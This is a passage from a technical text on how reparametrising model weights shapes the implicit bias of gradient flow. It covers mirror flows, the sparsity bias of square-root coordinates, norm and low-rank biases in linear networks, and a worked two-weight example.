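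Vega, Molinari and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization by Reparametrization*, study this effect in general. Suppose that the original parameters are β = q(θ), and J is the Jacobian of q. Gradient flow on θ then moves β at the rate

dβ/dt = −JJᵀ∇L(β)

In many cases, JJᵀ is the inverse of the Hessian of some convex function F(β). The result, known as a mirror flow, is gradient flow with the Hessian of F as its metric. For squared error and other convex losses that depend on linear predictions, the flow ends at the solution z that minimises

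F(z) − F(β₀) − ∇F(β₀)ᵀ(z − β₀)

where β₀ is the starting point. For w = u², F is a quarter of the sum of w log w − w. With a small starting value a for every weight, the largest term to minimise is the sum of the weights times log(1/a)/4. This is why the flow approaches the solution with the smallest sum of absolute weights, which tends to be sparse. Smaller starting values strengthen the bias but slow down training.

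No function F works for a fully connected linear network with two layers, β = Ww, where W is a matrix and w a vector. If the two layers start out balanced, however, a suitable F exists once we let time run at a varying speed:

F(β) = ⅔|β|^(3/2)

Vega and colleagues prove that this flow never breaks down, that its excess loss falls at least as fast as a constant divided by t, and that it converges to a particular solution. This F depends only on the length of β, so from a small start the flow approaches the shortest solution and is not biased towards sparse ones, in line with the lower bound for rotation-invariant learners. Products of two matrices can have a different bias. In some matrix-recovery problems that use them, gradient flow from small starting values converges to the solution with the smallest sum of singular values, which tends to have low rank.

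When the Fisher matrix is invertible, natural gradient flow passes through the same functions whether we store w or u, so the square-root trick has no effect on it. An engineer who wants a sparse solution would have to add a penalty to the loss or change the output metric.

A bias towards sparsity helps only when the true weights are sparse. In the example with two weights, suppose the next input is (0, 1), so the correct prediction is the true value of w₂. If the true weights are (1, 0), the prediction from the square-root coordinates is off by 0.01 and the one from the ordinary coordinates by 0.4. If the true weights are (0.8, 0.4), the square-root coordinates are off by 0.39 and the ordinary ones are exactly right.
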